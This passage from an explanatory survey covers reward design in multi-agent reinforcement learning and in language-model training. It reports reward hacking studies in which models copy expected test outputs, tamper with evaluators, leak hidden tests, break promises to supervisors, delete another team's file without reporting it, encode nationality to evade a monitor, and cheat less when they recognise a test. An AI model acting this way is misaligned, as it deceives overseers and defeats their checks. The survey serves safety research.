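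The targets changed behaviour. In the two mixed populations that the researchers studied closely, agents with higher targets more often left a patch's last apple alone and kept further from other harvesters. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to pick.

### Can selfish partners exploit considerate agents?

Agents that take account of others can be exploited in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives its own reward and its partner's equal weight will always cooperate. A selfish partner learns to defect and gets 4, while the considerate agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the game Cleanup, where guilt worked only when most of the group had it, and they describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

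In the Stag Hunt, however, a selfish partner does best by hunting stag if the other agent reliably hunts stag too. This is why Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents earned more reward for themselves. But the partner has to be able to learn, because one that always hunts hare leaves the prosocial agent with nothing whenever it hunts stag.

For games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, one answer is to make consideration conditional. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running account with each partner. The account depends on influence, meaning how much an action changes the other agent's expected return compared with what the actor would do on average. Write $I_t^{\text{in}}$ for the partner's influence on the Reciprocator at time $t$ and $I_t^{\text{out}}$ for the Reciprocator's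 influence on the partner. The balance and the extra reward are

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I_t^{\text{in}} - I_t^{\text{out}} \qquad\qquad \text{extra reward} = B_{t-1}\times I_t^{\text{out}}$$

If the partner's actions have raised the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, the balance is 2. The Reciprocator then receives an extra reward of 2 for an action that raises the partner's return by 1, and the balance falls to 1. If it instead lowers the partner's return by 1, it receives a penalty of 2. With a balance of −2, the reward and penalty would be swapped, so the Reciprocator would gain by retaliating.

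Zhou and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent about −1 and mutual defection about −2. Two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. When a selfish learner played a Reciprocator, the selfish learner got −1.06 and the Reciprocator got −1.03, so the selfish agent had learned to cooperate.

MFOS, a method that learns over many training runs how to manipulate other learners, was a harder opponent. It scored −0.65 against a selfish learner, which scored only −1.88. It exploited a Reciprocator only slightly, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06.

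Reciprocity is less stable than it looks from those averages. In a version where the agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once a partner cooperated predictably, its actions matched its average behavior and so no longer counted as influence. The extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more, which restored the extra reward and led to cooperation again.

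### Agreements to share rewards

Another way to protect a considerate agent is to change its partner's incentives as well. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied *reward transfer*, in which agents agree before a game to give one another fixed shares of their rewards. Even an entirely selfish agent accepts the deal, because the others then have a reason to help it.

Willis and colleagues measure how severe a social dilemma is by the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that share is 75%, because a weight of 1/4 on the partner's reward is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

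With more agents, the answer depends on where the transfers go. Imagine $N$ agents in a circle, each of which can give up 1 to bring the next agent 3. If every agent spreads its transfers equally over all the others, an agent that helps its neighbour sees only a small part of the benefit. Helping pays only if agents keep no more than

$$\frac{3}{N+2}$$

of their rewards. That is 75% for two agents but only 9% for thirty. If each agent instead sends its whole transfer to the one that helps it, everyone can keep 75% however large the circle is. Willis and colleagues found both patterns in the games they analysed. In some, large groups had to share almost everything, while in others a suitable set of transfers kept the required share from growing.

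This protection works only if the agreement is binding and agents can check what the others earned. Otherwise, an agent could accept its partner's transfers and withhold its own. A designer who trains all the agents can program the transfers, but agents with different owners would need something like a legal contract.

### Rewards that shrink

All of these designs rely on information about other agents' rewards, which may be private or hard to measure. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, tried to make strong agents leave something for weak ones without using that information. An agent's reward shrinks if it has recently collected a lot:

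$$r_t' = r_t \times F(I_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the total reward the agent collected over the last $W$ steps. One choice for $F$ is $e^{-I_t/\tau}$, which falls gradually. Another is a step function, which gives the full reward up to a limit $\tau$ and nothing above it. A third turns the reward negative above the limit. Sun and colleagues recommend the step function because it worked for a wider range of limits.

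They tested the method in a small version of Gathering where one agent moved twice as fast as the other, with $W = 5$. When apples grew back every 5 steps, the fast agent left more for the slow one but still collected more itself, as intended. When apples took 20 steps to grow back, the fast agent still dominated.

The fast agent holds back when apples are plentiful but competes as hard as ever when they are scarce, which is when the slow agent most needs help. This is because apples eaten more than five steps ago no longer count towards the limit, so when apples are scarce the fast agent seldom reaches it and the next apple still earns the full reward. A longer memory might prolong the restraint, but it would also leave more apples uneaten. Even in the original design, the total harvest tended to fall, because new apples appeared only after someone had eaten the old ones.

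This kind of agent limits how many apples it eats, but it doesn't take account of others. Its reward doesn't depend on the slow agent, so it would leave apples uneaten even if it were alone on the map. The method also has no effect in a game that rewards only the result, because the agent has no earlier rewards to count.

### Putting a price on harm

Some harms, such as lying to a character in a story, don't reduce any agent's reward. A designer can penalize them directly by subtracting an amount from the agent's reward for each harmful act.

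A benchmark called MACHIAVELLI measures the trade-off between reward and harm. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels mark actions that involve things like deception, killing, stealing or gaining power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate agent on each of ten games to earn as many points as possible. They also trained agents with a penalty in the estimated value of each action:

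$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{harm score}(s,a) > \text{threshold}]$$

A language model assigns the harm scores, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for an action whose harm score exceeds the threshold. In the results below, points are a percentage of those available, and the other two columns are relative to a player that chooses at random.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
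|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, half steered | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Fully steered | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Agents trained only to score points committed 62% more violations than agents that played at random. Part of this increase may arise because the benchmark counts violations over a whole game, and skilled players survive longer and so make more choices. The penalty reduced violations by about 35% and points by only 7%. Much of the harm evidently did little to help the agents score, as one would expect when they had no reason to avoid it.

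The "steered" agents use Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which needs no retraining. During play, it mixes the choices of an agent trained for points with those of a classifier that recognizes a particular harm:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasize that steering produced fewer violations than the penalty did. But half steering ($\alpha = 0.5$) lost almost half the points while reducing violations only slightly further, and full steering ($\alpha = 1$) scored no better than random play. The method is more convincing for a single harm. Agents fully steered away from killing did so only half as often as the random player. The totals in the table average over agents that were each steered away from one harm, so they may understate how much steering against several harms at once could reduce violations.

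Targeting one harm can also increase another. Steering that reduced killing and physical harm tended to increase deception and spying, because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games. The same could happen with a penalty that covers only some harms.

### Capping harm

A penalty deters harm only if the designer sets it high enough. In the earlier example, ruining 50 harvests raised the win rate from 80% to 90%, so a penalty of 0.001 per harvest was too low and it had to exceed 0.002. The designer could have calculated that threshold only by knowing how much ruining the harvests raised the win rate.

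*Constrained reinforcement learning* sets a limit on harm instead:

$$\text{maximize } P(\text{win}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \le d$$

A common way to solve this is to let the training process find the price. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average harm with the limit, $d$, and adjusts the price, $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average harm} - d)\bigr)$$

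Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty per unit of harm rises while the agent's harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the example, the penalty would settle around 0.002. If the harmful strategy won 95% of games, the penalty would rise to about 0.003 without the designer changing it.

Because the limit applies to the average across games, an agent with $d = 1$ can ruin all 50 harvests in 2% of games and none in the rest. This raises its win rate from 80% to 80.2%, so the best policy ruins as many harvests as the limit allows. A designer who considers even one such game unacceptable has to set the limit to zero or apply it to each game separately. The agent may also exceed the limit during training while the penalty is still rising, which matters if it is learning in the real world.

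### Staying close to human play

Penalties and caps require someone to define harm in advance, but people have many expectations of one another that nobody has written down. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Self-play could teach a group of cars a good rule for who goes first, but the rule would be dangerous if human drivers followed a different one.

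Their solution is to penalize an agent for straying from human behaviour. They first train a policy, $h$, to imitate people, then subtract a penalty from the agent's expected reward, $u$:

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

The sum is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the agent's policy, $\pi$, is from the human one. If each action $a$ has a fixed value $Q(a)$, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to $h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

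Suppose attacking an ally is worth 0.6 and supporting it is worth 0.5, and people attack in only 1% of such situations. If the penalty for departing from human behavior has weight $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent attacks 2.7% of the time. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 raises that to 99.6%. A strong penalty therefore makes the agent act as people usually do unless departing from that brings a large gain.

An agent can stay close to human play without becoming weaker. Jacob and colleagues combined imitation with a search over possible moves in chess and Go. With suitable settings, the resulting programs predicted human moves more accurately than programs that used imitation alone, and won most games against them.

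The larger test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need one another's support to advance, but only one can win outright. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a version without conversation, so players had to signal their intentions through their moves. Its Diplodocus agents trained by self-play with the human penalty, then played in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score 14.3%.

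| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, where it had no allies. In games with six people, it performed slightly below average. Each agent played only 50 games, so the difference between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

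An agent that began by imitating people still drifted away from human habits when it then trained by ordinary self-play. It scored 15% against a varied group of other agents, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. AlphaStar also did better when the penalty for straying from human play stayed in place during training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the human policy fixed throughout training to prevent the same drift.

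The penalty did not reward Diplodocus for helping its allies. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$, which is almost no penalty, and used larger values, up to 0.1, to model how the other players would behave. It cooperated well mainly because it could predict what people would do and how they would respond. This probably also protected it from exploitation by its six opponents, who were all trying to beat it.

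A related agent, Cicero, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero reached human level by combining a language model with planning and reinforcement learning.

Penalizing an agent for departing from human play requires a large record of people doing the task, and the agent picks up their habits, good and bad. If the people in the record usually turn on their allies near the end of a game, the penalty will discourage the agent from staying loyal.

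## Do language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards behave the same way?

Like Diplodocus, a language model first learns to imitate people, by predicting text they have written. Developers then often train it further on tasks whose results a program can check, giving a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Models trained this way sometimes take shortcuts, but most of the known shortcuts earn reward because the check accepts answers it shouldn't, so using the same check to give rewards more often wouldn't remove them.

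### Eight answers to one problem

Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes an answer, and a program called a checker or grader scores it. For a maths problem, the checker might compare the final number with the correct one. For a programming task, it usually runs the model's code on a set of tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. The model receives a single reward at the end of its answer, even if the answer contains thousands of tokens.

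Many developers have the model answer each problem several times, then compare the answers. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same problem and two of them pass. One solves the problem. The other just lists the test inputs with the expected output for each, so it would fail on any other input. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and a simple version of the update credits each answer with its reward minus that average:

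| Answer | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | +0.75 |
| Copies the expected outputs | 1 | +0.75 |
| Fails (six answers) | 0 | −0.25 each |

The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing answers and lowers it for the tokens in the other answers. The real solution and the copied outputs get the same credit because the checker gave them the same reward.

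Over many updates, training favours whichever approach passes more reliably. Suppose the model tries to solve the problem in 90% of its answers and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. In the other 10% it copies the expected outputs, which always passes. Its overall pass rate is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28. An attempt to solve the problem then gets an average credit of 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08, and copying gets 1 − 0.28 = +0.72. The model learns to copy, although real solutions made up nearly two-thirds of its passes. The gap would narrow if its attempts succeeded more often, but even if they always succeeded, the two approaches would only earn equal credit.

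A common variant divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so a passing answer gets +1.73. If only one answer in eight passes, its credit rises to +2.65. A lone pass on a hard problem is therefore reinforced especially strongly, even if the model passed by a trick.

### Problems that are too hard

If all eight answers in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one solution in only about 8% of its groups of eight. In the other groups, a program with one small bug gets the same reward as nonsense.

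A sparse reward can make a faulty checker more harmful. When the model can't yet solve a problem, only answers that exploit the checker can pass, so they get all the positive credit. Partial credit would let the model learn from honest attempts, but answers that exploit the checker would still get full marks.

The model also has to find the shortcut before training can reinforce it, so a faulty checker doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting models to reward-hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily in supervised training.

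### Learning what the grader rewards

Finished models differ widely in how often they exploit a checker. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluated their work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference in exploit rates.

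*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines a more general habit called *reward-seeking*, defined as basing one's behaviour on what one believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it expects the grader to reward that.

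Reward-seeking is hard to detect because developers usually try to reward what they want, so a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues made the two conflict by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy wrote code in the style its grader supposedly rewarded, the model was following the grader. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

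The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The method may therefore overstate how much some models follow graders, although Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to that model's training instead.

They then tested four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more on average. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, the results changed much less across checkpoints.

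A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to complete a coding task. This time the documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, with OpenAI's leadership wanting the opposite. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
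|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise in most attempts before exposure to the documents. That rate stayed about the same with documents describing a grader that rewarded completion, but fell nearly to zero with documents describing one that rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

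Reward-seeking therefore increased with more reinforcement learning in this run, and Højmark and colleagues found that alternative explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, didn't adequately account for it. But they didn't compare this run with one that used denser rewards, so they can't show that sparse rewards were responsible. A model could just as well learn to please a grader that scores every step. These checkpoints also hadn't gone through the safety training that released models receive.

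Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models to reward-hack. On one coding-style choice, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's blog post on the study, this fits Redwood's judgement that the Kimi model had picked up reward hacking less strongly.

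*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier OpenAI study, tested how far learning to cheat spreads to other bad behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, the same as a version that hadn't learned to hack. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active, and they conclude that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviours. The effect was milder than that of training on bad advice or insecure code.

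### Competing for customers and votes

Rewarding a language model for beating a rival can train it to mislead people if misleading them works. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for a product, campaign messages for a political candidate or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who chose between two messages at a time. The researchers then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred and discarded the other.

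This is supervised training on winning answers, which is simpler than the update in the eight-answer example, but the signal is still win or lose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages, which gave it much richer feedback about why a message won.

GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The figures are percentages of messages:

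| Model | Behaviour | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen | Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen | Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama | Misrepresenting a product | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
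| Llama | Populist campaign rhetoric | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama | Campaign disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama | Social media disinformation | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten results got worse with training, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Most of the changes were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, represents a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results those two numbers come from different training methods.

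The harm didn't always come with a competitive benefit. When Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches, it won just 50.08% of contests against its untrained self, yet it misrepresented products more often. Win rates in other cases were higher, reaching 57.5%. In a test with real people, participants picked the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices.

Comparing the results with and without comments helps test whether sparse feedback was to blame for the harmful content. Averaged over the ten rows, harmful content rose by about one percentage point either way. The simulated audience saw only the messages and had no product description to check them against, so it couldn't reliably spot false claims. Its more detailed feedback taught the model more about persuasion, but the reward still didn't depend on whether the claims were true.

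### Reasoning models and shared resources

Some studies have tested whether *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, are less cooperative. Developers typically train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual test is a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally among them. If four players share a pot that doubles, each point contributed returns two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor, which makes the game a social dilemma.

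*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) placed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in groups with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, and ran 100 games for each mix of the two. Groups with more copies of o1 cooperated less and earned less. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o became less cooperative too. Google's models showed the same difference in cooperation. Results for punishing selfish players were less consistent. Reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in one game and more in two others.

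*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference in a public goods game where players could join an institution that enforces contributions. Conventional models almost never free-rode, while reasoning models did so much more often and earned less overall.

This looks like the behaviour of the self-interested learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the cause may be different. Both studies compared finished models, which differ in data, size and instructions as well as rewards. Reasoning could also produce the effect directly, since a model that works out its own best move in a public goods game will find that it should contribute nothing. To isolate the effect of pass-or-fail training, researchers would have to train one model only on something like maths and compare how much it contributes before and after.

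### Fewer kinds of solution

As Sinha and colleagues argued, training on a final reward favours the more common of two equally good outcomes. The same can happen with two correct ways of solving a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 20% of its answers and by a rare one in 2%, and gets the rest wrong. In a group of eight answers, the common method has an 83% chance of appearing at least once and the rare one has a 15% chance. Each correct answer gets the same credit, but the common method is rewarded about ten times as often.

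If we treat each method as a single choice and apply the exact softmax update described earlier, the model uses the common method in about 94% of its answers and the rare one in about 1% by the time its pass rate reaches 95%. The rare method's share of correct answers falls from one in eleven to roughly one in 75, although the checker rewards both methods equally.

The model now does much better on a single attempt, but it may do worse on problems that need the unusual method. If its new tendencies carry over to such a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87% to about 73%.

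Real language models don't choose from a fixed set of methods, so this calculation shows only how narrowing can happen. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy fell with many policy-gradient algorithms, which is consistent with the calculation. Entropy is an imperfect measure of variety, though, because a model can become more predictable in its wording while still using several methods. Denser rewards wouldn't necessarily help preserve variety, since a checker that rewarded every correct step would also reward the common method more often.

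### How much do models cheat now?

In July 2026, cheating looked like a problem for every leading developer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five of the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them did not admit it when asked. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup (cited in Højmark and colleagues). In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

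By December, the best results were much better. On December 1, the safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

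OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The seven models with the lowest rates all came from those two companies. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so the improvement is far from universal. The July and December tests used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show exactly how much cheating has fallen.

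Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognizing a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

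peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a wider set of tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss because the model misreported numbers it used in its own code. peralice calls these results very tentative. Still, the large drop in cheating in response to one sentence is a reason to doubt that a low cheating rate on a recognizable test will carry over to ordinary use.

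Developers haven't shown which of their changes reduced misbehaviour. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to improvements ranging from its pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Better grading may well have helped, but OpenAI changed too much at once to measure its effect.

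### Better checkers

The simplest remedy for the copied outputs is to run the code on tests that the model hasn't seen. In the eight-answer example, the copied program then fails and only the real solution passes. This makes the reward even sparser and lowers its average to 0.125. The solution therefore gets a credit of +0.875, and the copied program is discouraged with a credit of −0.125, like the other failures.

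*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching such tricks on programming tasks where an agent could easily copy expected outputs or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little.

Suppose that copying always passes the tests, but the judge catches a fraction $d$ of the copied programs and changes their reward to 0. Copying then earns an average reward of $1-d$. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the judge must catch more than 80% of copied programs to make honest attempts the better strategy. If they succeed 60% of the time, it must catch more than 40%. Strict checking therefore matters most on the problems the model solves least often.

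Training against a judge can also select for shortcuts that the judge misses. If the judge catches every obvious trick but overlooks a few subtle ones, only those still earn reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

Another approach is to look for loopholes before training starts. NIST, the US standards institute, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw, drew up a checklist from them, and built a system that audits agent benchmarks for these flaws. Such audits can remove known kinds of loophole, but a model may find one that nobody has listed.

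### Rewards for each step

Developers can also use *process supervision*, which scores the steps of an answer instead of only the result. This makes it easier to learn which steps helped, but it can also create new loopholes. If a model gets a small reward for every step that looks sensible, it may learn to add unnecessary ones, much like the CoastRunners boat that kept hitting the same blocks.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind show that step rewards don't prevent cheating. In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

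The model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The reward was neither rare nor all-or-nothing, so sparseness can't explain the cheating. The model controlled the tests used to grade its code, and the scoring didn't penalize it for making them too easy.

The second experiment used simulated loan applications. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. But the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

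With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For two otherwise identical applications, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's with doubt. It almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed, which confirmed that it was still using nationality.

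### MONA

In both experiments, the model prepared the shortcut in one step and collected the reward in the next. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive to do this. It trains each action only on $r_t + A_t$, the action's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, rather than on the whole return as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The overseer judges whether the action seems useful for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turned out. The training is short-sighted in the sense that $\gamma = 0$, and Farquhar and colleagues note that some people call this greedy. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps.

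Suppose a model earns 0.1 for writing correct tests, whether they are thorough or trivial, and its code would then pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step using only the 0.1 that both kinds earn, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easier.

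Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards. In the programming experiment, MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the thorough tests. In the loan experiment, MONA reached roughly the highest score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

In the third experiment, which had more steps, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box, which let it push in a second and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's data for a version with neural networks. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures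 were 0% and 99.9%.

The method depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one variant of the loan experiment, the overseer judged each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model then made the loan decision. The trained model learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. Approval has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, because approval based on results brings back the incentive to manipulate those results.

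Real overseers are also imperfect. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, and the best run showed no cheating but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Training lasted only 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so the agent mostly failed at the task. A longer run might have produced more intended behaviour, more cheating or both.

Even when MONA works as intended, it sacrifices some performance. In the loan experiment, the agent gave up the extra score available from using nationality, a gain nobody wanted. In other tasks, the agent could miss an excellent plan because the overseer doesn't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where developers can usually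 still detect cheating and fix the reward.

MONA also wouldn't have stopped the model from copying the expected outputs in the eight-answer example. If the whole program counts as one step, the model takes the shortcut and gets the reward in the same step, so short-sighted training reinforces the shortcut just as ordinary training does.

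## How do sparse rewards relate to other reward failures, and how can the cause be found?

A program that copies the expected outputs, a boat that circles and a pair of hunters who settle for hare all disappoint their designers, but they need very different remedies. Better tests would stop the copying but would not help the hunters. Researchers have mostly sorted such failures by what is wrong with the reward. A sparse reward can have those faults too, but even one that is exactly right can leave an agent with a bad strategy.

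### Specification gaming

In the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching it. The arm turned the red block upside down, which is much easier than stacking.

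Krakovna and colleagues trace the examples to several sources, including careless reward shaping, as with the CoastRunners boat, and an incomplete description of the desired result, as with the Lego blocks. A reward learned from human judgements can also go wrong if the agent fools the judges. For example, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. Agents also exploit simulator bugs. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers working in the real world don't have simulator bugs, but they may wrongly assume, for example, that a city's traffic software has no security holes.

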